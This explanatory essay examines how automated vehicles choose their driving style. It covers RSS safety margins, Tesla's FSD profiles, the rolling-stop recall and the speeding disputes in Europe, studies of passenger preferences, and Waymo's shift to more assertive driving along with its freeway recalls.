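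In *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested a calibrated version of the formula on 200 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai. In simulation, they replaced the human driver with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance automatically, and added RSS. The average time to collision was 2.86 s longer than with the human drivers, but only 0.94 s longer than with cruise control alone, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the cruise control. The comparison with human drivers is also biased in favor of both systems, because the team chose events in which the human had come within three seconds of a collision.

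Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022, amended in 2025) lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about what other road users might foreseeably do. It doesn't set values for those assumptions, so two cars that comply can still keep very different distances. The standard was developed under a chair from Intel and then an acting chair from Waymo. A companion guide (IEEE, 2024) covers how to choose and validate the values, but the IEEE working group states that following the guide does not guarantee a safe system.

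### A check on learned planners

RSS does not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so it can supervise a neural network as easily as hand-written code. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. The main planner drives while the car keeps at least the RSS distance. If the distance becomes too short, a switch hands control to a simple program that makes the required response, and returns control to the planner once the distance is comfortably safe.

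*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applies a gentler version to trained driving networks. It checks each command against five rules and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The rules include following distances based on RSS and cornering limits based on a simple model of how a car turns. This raised task success by 15% without retraining the network. But the check relies on the network's own perception of the scene, so it cannot correct for a car the network fails to detect.

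Other recent systems use safety rules that do not come from RSS. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds safety constraints in training and steers the planner away from unsafe paths as it chooses a path. On the NAVSIM benchmark, it produced 48% fewer zero-scoring plans than an established planner. Most published evidence for such checks comes from simulation or benchmarks, although Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet was using RSS.

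A check of this kind lets a developer train a policy for humanlike driving and leave the minimum safety margin to a rule. How well the two work together depends on the rule's parameters. A policy that followed other cars as people do would break a 2.2 s limit more than half the time, so the rule would control much of the driving. With a 1.2 s limit, the rule would override the policy far less often.

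Two projects vary the strictness of the safety check with the situation. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting other vehicles' movements, estimates RSS limits from how nearby traffic has been moving, to reduce over-caution. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the check stricter when the policy is less confident. In early tests with small model race cars, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed check in the conditions the check was designed for. It was also as safe as the strictest fixed check outside those conditions.

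## Tesla's rolling stops, its speed profiles and what passengers prefer

Rules such as Mobileye's set a minimum safety margin, but someone still has to choose the rest of a car's driving style. Tesla has left part of that choice to its customers. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates, brakes and changes lanes, while a person at the wheel supervises and stays legally responsible. An early test version offered a profile called "Assertive", which, according to the motoring site CarExpert, kept a smaller gap to the car in front, changed lanes more often, and could roll through stop signs.

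### A rolling stop written as a rule

Tesla released the rolling stop in October 2020 and allowed it only under seven conditions. These are listed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The owner had to switch the feature on. The junction had to be an all-way stop, where every driver must stop, and every road into it needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be moving below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), have a good enough view, and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a full stop.

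NHTSA met with Tesla twice in January 2022. Ten days after the first meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the rolling-stop feature with a software update. The stated reason was that failing to stop might increase the risk of a collision, though Tesla knew of no crash the feature had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "there were no safety issues". According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Musk said the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear.

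Musk's argument is reasonable if the car sees everything. The conditions limit rolling stops to almost empty junctions, where a full stop gains very little, and many human drivers roll through with less care than that. But the car could only check what it had detected, so it would still have rolled through if its cameras had missed a cyclist. A full stop gives the cameras and the supervising driver a little more time to notice the cyclist. The legal requirement to stop protects against the mistakes of drivers who feel sure that nobody is coming.

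In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could go straight from turn-only lanes, fail to stop completely, and break speed limits. Both recalls came before version 12, which uses a single driving network. The rolling stop of 2020 was humanlike, but engineers had programmed it, so it is not an example of a network learning a bad habit.

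### Choosing which drivers to copy

Version 12 made the choice of human examples much more important. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for an exemption from European vehicle rules, describes the network as learning to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), staff graded video clips from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do. Tesla then trained the network on the clips with good grades, which was meant to make it drive better than the average customer.

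The method depends on the graders and their instructions. According to the trade site newmobility.news, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had reviewed such footage, and seven said they would not trust the system to drive them. The sample is small, and the employees' distrust of the system does not show that they graded badly.

Selection is hardest where nearly all drivers, including good ones, break the rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that only one clip in 50 at a stop sign shows a full stop. A clone trained on all the clips would stop 2% of the time. To make it stop 99% of the time, engineers would have to give each full stop a weight $w$ such that

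$$\frac{0.02\,w}{0.02\,w+0.98}=0.99$$

which gives $w\approx 4{,}850$. Such heavy weighting carries a risk, because the rare clips may have something else in common. If people stopped fully mainly when another car was crossing, the network might learn to stop for the car instead of the sign.

In Europe, Tesla also pays trained drivers to provide examples of good driving. They drove about 2 million miles manually to collect what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data. This is closer to Waymo's use of fleet drivers than to learning from the public's driving.

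The results at stop signs were among the weakest in Tesla's own European tests. On fixed routes through six cities, the cars passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% of tests at intersections generally. A car failed a test if the safety driver judged it necessary to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The published totals do not separate rolling stops from other faults. Tesla classified none of the 191 stop-sign failures as safety-critical.

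### From a speed cap to five profiles

Older versions of FSD let owners set a maximum speed. With version 14, in autumn 2025, Tesla replaced that setting with profiles, and in October it added one called "Mad Max". Drivers soon reported that cars using it sped and rolled through stop signs. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) describes five profiles as of August 2026, from the timid "Sloth" to Mad Max. Each profile sets the car's speed and how readily it overtakes and changes lanes.

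Many owners want to choose speed and driving style separately. Someone may want few lane changes but a normal speed, or quick progress without exceeding the limit. The profiles also change between software updates. Some owners complained that Standard drove too fast, while others said Mad Max drove below the limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, nevertheless called a maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a solution that causes more trouble than it solves. Tesla wants the system to learn what its occupants like.

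Drivers still pay the fine when the car speeds. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reported tickets in August 2026 for driving at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the second with the car on the Standard profile. After Tesla removed the speed cap, owners remained responsible for a speed they could no longer set directly, although they could still brake or switch the system off.

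### The federal inquiry

NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns, running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on red. Some cars had stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red. Several incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem.

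A driver watching a car wait at a red light does not expect it to set off, and so may have little chance to stop it. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car gave a warning and enough time to respond, as well as whether it broke the law. Predictability matters to the supervising driver too, because a car can surprise them with a move they could easily have prevented with a second's notice.

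By December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) listed 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA had also added violations at railway crossings to the inquiry, and it asked Tesla for monthly mileage and a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Calculating a violation rate from the reports would require the mileage, and drivers may not have reported every violation. Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026. In early September 2026 the inquiry was still at the preliminary stage and had led to no recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

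NHTSA did not include speeding in its list of violations, so the inquiry is mostly about errors, such as driving into oncoming traffic, and not about the driving style of the Mad Max profile. Tesla could remove the rolling stop within weeks because it had a switch and written conditions. Engineers cannot simply switch off an error inside a network. They can correct the training examples or add a check, but they then have to test whether the error has gone everywhere or only at the junction where people noticed it.

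A driving profile may combine behaviour Tesla intended with behaviour the network copied by accident. If engineers use recordings of aggressive drivers to teach a network an aggressive style, it may learn their rolling stops along with the speed Tesla wanted, because the two habits often occur in the same recordings. Combining speed with other driving habits in one profile makes it harder for an owner or regulator to tell which were intended.

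### The case for keeping up with traffic

In Europe, Tesla has asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. The argument for this is sensible. If a car drives at 50 km/h in a stream moving at 60 km/h, with one car every 40 m, a faster car catches up with it about every 14 seconds and has to brake or change lanes. Drivers who expect everyone to go at 60 may also notice the slower car late.

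David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964) is the classic evidence for this argument. Solomon found that drivers on American rural highways were involved in more crashes the further their speed was from the average, whether above or below it. But later researchers pointed out that some of the slow cars were slowing down to turn, which is risky for other reasons. Solomon also found that crashes were more severe at higher speeds.

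Kloeden, McLean and colleagues (1997) found a different pattern on city streets. In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement*, they compared cars in injury crashes in Adelaide with other cars passing the same places. Where the limit was 60 km/h, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above it. Cars travelling below 60 had no significantly higher risk than cars travelling at 60. A benefit from matching traffic is therefore more plausible on highways than on streets where people walk.

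Matching the speed of traffic might prevent some crashes, but these are also often milder than the crashes it makes worse. If a car at 60 km/h runs into the back of an equally heavy one at 50 km/h and they stay together after the impact, each changes speed by only 5 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops just in time at 30 km/h. At 44 km/h, it travels 6 m before braking begins and hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h.

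Tesla supports its request with a study of 708 moments in which its European test cars were driving above the limit. After removing slow traffic, 680 remained, and in 98% of these the Tesla was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. This result is weaker than it looks, because every sample had another vehicle ahead or behind, and a car following another one cannot go faster for long without overtaking or hitting it. The study left out empty roads, where traffic doesn't limit the car's speed. It also compared the Tesla with other traffic instead of the limit, so a car doing 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would pass if the vehicles around it did the same.

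European regulators disagree about how much speeding by Tesla's system matters. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the Dutch vehicle authority made more than 1,000 test runs of its own before approving the system in April 2026. Several countries then recognised the approval. In June, Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to refuse approval until Tesla disabled the system's ability to speed, arguing that systematic speeding weakens both the law and the safety benefit expected of automation. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* gives the common American reply that people in the US speed almost every day and often treat the limit as a minimum.

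That reply is about local habit, which varies from place to place. According to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026), Swedish and Finnish officials object that Tesla's training data come disproportionately from Californian roads. A car whose Californian habits make it predictable in Los Angeles may behave surprisingly on an icy road in Finland. Matching the speed of nearby cars deals with only part of this problem, because it copies the local speed without the reasons for it.

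The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, wants the EU to reject two functions of Tesla's system but leave the rest open to approval. The first, Speed Offset, lets a driver set the car's top speed a fixed percentage above the limit, which ETSC (2026) argues breaks UN and EU rules. According to auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the percentage can be as high as 50, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The second, Contextual Max Speed, adjusts the top speed based on what the cameras detect, including other vehicles. The council accepts using signs and road layout to work out the limit, but objects to using the speed of other cars because they may all be speeding.

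Matching the traffic's speed creates a further problem if many cars do it. A human who keeps to the limit on a single-lane road slows everyone behind. Automated cars that match the traffic lose this effect, and once most cars on a road copy each other, a few fast drivers could set the pace for all of them. Tesla has since promised to exceed limits by no more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report from October 2026. Observers then expected an EU vote in December at the earliest.

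### A road test in Brussels

An independent test in July 2026 found a different cause of speeding. The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days. The group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region, with an average of 44 km/h on those sections. auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* adds that this was 16 of 29 sections, and that the 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds on each section.

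The testers had chosen the Standard profile, set Speed Offset to zero and turned Contextual Max Speed off, so they had not asked the car to speed. The car often read a 30 sign correctly and showed the number briefly, but then displayed 50 as the limit in force and drove accordingly. It showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the sections. In six streets where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, it never showed the right limit and tried several times to overtake.

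Yet the testers also found the car cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, often letting them go first. Flanders' transport minister had praised its "defensive driving style" in The Brussels Times' *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads* (2026). A car that drives this way can still be going too fast to stop for someone it sees late.

The test used a single car in dry weather, and the group that ran it has a cause to promote. But the faults recurred at many places, and the choice of route can't easily explain a display that shows the wrong limit. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry responded that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" (The Straits Times, *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds*, 2026), but that answer is less convincing when the car gives the driver the wrong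 limit.

### People want a calmer car than they think

Tesla plans to fit the car to its occupants, so it needs a way to find out what they like. The obvious method is to copy each owner's driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea. Fifteen people drove in a simulator and returned later to experience an automated car driving in several styles, including their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

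People tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, although they had actually driven more aggressively. If a car asked its owner whether it should copy their driving, the owner might therefore say yes and then dislike the result. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation, which is a reason not to use one level of aggressiveness everywhere. The study was small and used a simulator, which carries no danger, so the size of the difference on real roads is uncertain.

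One likely reason is that passengers don't control the braking. Drivers know when they are about to brake and can brake harder if they have misjudged the gap, while passengers have to wait and see. A gap that feels comfortable to people when they are driving can therefore feel too short when something else is driving.

Humanlike driving still has some appeal to passengers, particularly when it is careful. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 24 people experience three driving styles in a moving simulator. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning controller that drove less like a person. Participants found both human styles more comfortable and natural than the controller. They found the defensive human style more comfortable than the aggressive one, especially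 on difficult roads, though people who enjoy risk judged the aggressive style more natural.

Tesla's own figures loosely fit this pattern. Tesla found that cars using FSD had 83–95% fewer harsh accelerations and 55–75% fewer episodes of hard cornering than Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features. The software seems to drive more gently than owners do. But owners choose when to use it, and they may drive by hand when the road gets difficult. Tesla also acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather or time of day.

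How a company collects preferences will affect what it concludes passengers want. If it learns from how owners drive, it will probably make the car too aggressive for them as passengers. If it learns from the moments when owners take over, it hears mainly from people who are annoyed or frightened, and it misses those who enjoy being driven at 20 km/h over the limit, because they never take over.

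### Guessing who is driving

*Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?* (Cascetta, Cartenì and Di Francesco, 2022) describes a version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. In Italy, 546 passengers who could not see the driver rode in cars with driver assistance and said whether a human or the software had just braked, accelerated or kept the lane. In most conditions they did no better than guessing. In a few, including some moderate braking and lane keeping at high speed, they were right 62–69% of the time.

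Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) got a less favourable result in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*. They gave 69 people rides on real roads, with either a human or an automated system driving. Passengers recognised the automated system more often than chance, but their answers were close to chance when a human drove. The two studies used different systems and tasks, and a single press of the brakes gives a passenger much less evidence than a whole ride.

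A result close to chance also means little unless the sample is large. With 50 answers in one condition, anything from about 36% to 64% correct is compatible with guessing, so the test could miss a fairly noticeable difference.

Passing the test would not show that a car drives well, because a reckless human would pass and a car might fail for braking more smoothly than people do. The test is useful for finding habits that feel mechanical to passengers, such as jerky braking. It does not measure how the car seems to a cyclist beside it, who may judge it by other things, such as how early it slows down.

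### The people outside the car

All of these experiments asked the people inside. Suppose a faster style saves a passenger $\Delta t$ seconds, each worth $c$, and adds expected harm $\Delta r_{\text{in}}$ for those in the car and $\Delta r_{\text{out}}$ for everyone else. A passenger who considers only the car's occupants prefers the faster style when

$$c\,\Delta t>\Delta r_{\text{in}}$$

but it is worth its cost to everyone together only when

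$$c\,\Delta t>\Delta r_{\text{in}}+\Delta r_{\text{out}}$$

In a 30 km/h zone, the added risk from speeding falls mostly on people outside the car. Driving one kilometre at 44 km/h instead of 30 saves 38 seconds, but a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30, according to World Health Organization figures cited by johanna.be. The pedestrian doesn't benefit from the time saved and has no say in the choice of profile. On an empty motorway, the occupants bear more of the risk themselves, so there is a stronger case for letting their preferences decide.

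Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance switched on ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. A single crash cannot establish a rate, and this one does not show that a driving style was to blame. But it does show why the owner's consent is not enough to justify how a car treats stop signs, because the harm can fall on other people.

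Many people like defensive cars, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Someone may choose a gentle style for comfort and still want to exceed the speed limit, since a smooth ride at 44 km/h feels no more dangerous than one at 30 km/h. One workable division would let passengers choose what mostly affects them, such as how softly the car accelerates, and leave speed limits, stop signs and the minimum following distance to public rules. Following distance affects both passengers and other road users, because a longer gap may comfort the passenger and protect the car ahead but annoy the driver behind.

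Tesla's robotaxis make the division more pressing, because no owner is at the wheel to take responsibility. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars and lists four reports, three of which are videos from social media and none of which involves a crash. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

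## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

Passengers in a driverless taxi don't choose a driving profile, so the company sets one style for everyone. Waymo made its style more assertive in 2025. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) described the earlier cars as the most polite drivers in San Francisco. If a Waymo car and another driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo car always let the other go first, Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). One frequent passenger stopped taking Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

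Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must not cross a double yellow line but must not obstruct traffic either. People will cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

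People in the city noticed other changes. A driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes in a zigzag through a tunnel. At a multilane four-way stop, a Waymo car set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a car started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because California law then gave them no way to cite a driverless car. The state has since changed this, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

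The evidence for rolling stops is weaker. One resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo car roll through a junction, and Waymo replied that it designs its cars to stop fully. These reports are all anecdotes, and people who have heard about a change tend to look for signs of it. Bindley does not report how Waymo's engineers changed the driving. They may have given recordings of human drivers more weight, changed a reward or adjusted a setting by hand, and each would carry different risks.

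### How other people forecast a car

A driver turning across traffic acts on a forecast of where the oncoming car will be in a few seconds. The forecast depends on the car's movements and on what drivers who move that way usually do next. If $m$ is the movement that someone observes, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the car will yield:

$$\frac{P(\text{yield}\mid m)}{P(\text{go}\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid\text{yield})}{P(m\mid\text{go})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{yield})}{P(\text{go})}$$

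Suppose, using invented figures, that half of drivers yield to a pedestrian at a certain crossing. Of the drivers who yield, 80% slow down early, compared with 10% of those who don't. A pedestrian who sees a car slow early can then be 89% sure that it will yield. Now suppose an automated car also yields half the time and slows early in 80% of those cases, but it slows early in 60% of the cases where it drives through, because its software is briefly unsure. The probability that it will yield after slowing early is then only 57%, but the pedestrian still assumes 89% from experience with human drivers.

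Drivers expect the car ahead to keep moving unless they see a reason for it to stop. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react to an unexpected stop travels 21 m before braking. If they are following 15 m behind and both cars brake equally hard, they will hit the car ahead. If they had seen a reason to stop, such as a light changing, they would have started braking sooner.

Very precise driving can mislead people too. A car that measures distances accurately can pass a parked van with 30 cm to spare, but a nearby cyclist may see the narrow gap and think the driver hasn't noticed the van. The passenger who now takes Waymo downtown told Bindley that the cars get closer to other cars than a human driver would.

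Robotics researchers distinguish predictable motion, which matches what people expect from a machine whose goal they already know, from legible motion, which lets people work out the goal early. A car that plans to yield could brake late and smoothly, as many drivers do. Braking earlier than necessary takes a little longer but makes the intention clear, because drivers who mean to go almost never do it. Moving promptly can also be legible, since a car that reaches a four-way stop first and sets off at once leaves little doubt about who is going.

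Pedestrians often rely on their prediction of what a car will do without checking it. *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) cites a field study in which pedestrians rarely looked at a car until it "misbehaved" by approaching aggressively without slowing. According to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), people infer intentions from a car's path and expect an automated car to drive like a reasonable human.

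This does not require an exact copy of human driving. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) suggests, as a thought experiment, that drivers might not notice that simple programs were driving the cars around them, as long as the cars kept up their speed and did not brake too hard. People do notice some differences, though. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the human-driven vehicles normal and the automated ones "aggressive, reckless". Every participant said they changed their driving in response to the other vehicles, sometimes by speeding up to merge ahead of them. These controllers were experimental, so the results do not describe Waymo's cars.

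### The planner that freezes

Ludwick's complaint about passive cars matches a known problem in robotics. A planner has to allow for errors in its forecasts of what other people will do, and these errors grow the further ahead it forecasts. Suppose a car needs four seconds to move into a 20 m gap between two others, and its planner allows for an error of 2 m per second in each car's forecast position. After four seconds, each could be 8 m further into the gap, which leaves 4 m for a car that is 5 m long. The planner therefore rejects the merge, and if every gap in heavy traffic is about this size, the car never merges.

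This is called the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how cautious forecasts can together block every path through a crowd. Better forecasts do not solve the problem if the planner ignores cooperation. In the merging example, the driver behind the gap may close it if nobody moves in but slow down if a car starts to merge. A planner that treats that driver's path as fixed will find no room, even if it perfectly forecasts what the driver would do if no car moved in.

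*Frozone* (2020) has a robot steer away from areas where pedestrians are likely to block it, but notes that freezing is hard to avoid in denser crowds unless people cooperate. The robot in *L2B* (2020) is more assertive and acts to clear a path for itself. Waymo's cars now seem to do something similar. In 2026 a Los Angeles Times columnist described a rush-hour ride in which the car nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, annoying other drivers. Waiting for a comfortable gap might have taken a long time.

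Many successes with robots may not carry over to busier places. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations do not report tests in crowds denser than those the robot trained in. A slow robot that misjudges a pedestrian also does much less damage than a car.

Stopping when unsure can cause serious problems for others. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, but many froze, and the remote staff who normally help were overloaded. The power cut came after Waymo had made its cars more assertive,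 so they still stopped when the software was unsure, even with the new driving style.

### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

Another problem appears once people learn that a car will always give way. In the junction game described earlier, a driver facing a car that always waits loses nothing by going and 3 points by waiting, so everyone goes first. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, cite Adam Millard-Ball, who makes a version of this argument and predicts that many road users will exploit such cars.

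Because a collision is so much worse than a wait in that game, an assertive car needs to go first only about 3% of the time, as long as others believe that it sometimes will. But they will believe this only if it sometimes does go when they expected it to wait, and those encounters are the most likely to end in a crash. Real drivers also do not calculate odds this way.

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for signs in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that other drivers exploit the recording car. They compared cut-ins in front of it with cut-ins in front of nearby human-driven cars.

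| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of another car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers left about 2 m less space in front of the Waymo car, and the difference remained when the team compared cases at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m). Some drivers may have been exploiting a car they expected to give way, while others may have correctly judged that it would brake smoothly.

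The shorter gaps are less dangerous than they look because the car cutting in was typically pulling away from the Waymo car. In 91% of these cut-ins, the gap was not closing. At the median speed advantage, the shorter gap would grow as long as the one left for human drivers in about one second. But a driver who cuts in and then brakes removes this advantage. In one example from the paper, the gap shrank from 7.6 m to 5 m.

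The study is also weak evidence about automated driving. Cornelisse and colleagues, who used the same dataset, say an expert drove the recording car by hand. If so, other drivers were responding to a careful human in a car covered with sensors. The median lane change lasted only 0.6 seconds, close to the detection program's minimum of 0.5, so some events may be tracking errors. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, well before its cars became more assertive.

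Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which people accepted smaller gaps around an automated car and followed it more closely. Soni's team attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect on Waymo's current fleet is unknown.

### When staying out of the way was the wrong goal

A recall shows how trying not to obstruct traffic can go wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its software includes features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on to get out of the way.

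Police issued 12 citations for this between September and November, but no collisions occurred. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. The features were older than the update, and Waymo does not connect them with its more assertive style. The fault arose because a new prediction method interacted badly with an old rule about courtesy.

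The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Closed lanes and a police line

Waymo started offering driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that experts are now asking why freeways seem to be the hardest roads for self-driving cars. Many people had expected them to be the easiest because they have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians.

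The first problems came in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when one might be ahead. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

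The incidents resumed in the autumn, with eight more involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo released another update the next day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

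On 6 November, Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were holding traffic behind their cars while others cleared debris, a routine procedure known as a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which a Waymo car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer swerved into the opening, and the Waymo eventually fell back into line. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

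On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with trained staff at the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company called the incidents that led to the ban "largely isolated", while the regulator described them as recurring, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

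Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, an issue for which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, the company was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The second concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

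### What is known about the cause

SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions the more aggressive programming alongside the freeway incidents, but gives no evidence that one caused the other. In its first closed-lane recall, Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise construction zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Neither fault points to assertiveness, because even a very timid car would enter a closed lane if its software did not recognise the closure, and a car that gives another hazard too much priority is being cautious about the wrong thing. Waymo's November filing describes the fault as failing to recognise and avoid closed lanes, which does not point to assertiveness either.

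The traffic break is harder to interpret because the video is equally consistent with two explanations. The car may have been looking for a way around stopped vehicles, as Waymo wants its cars to do behind a delivery truck. Or it may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as a deliberate barrier, which could also have happened under the old driving style. It is not clear from the published accounts which explanation is correct.

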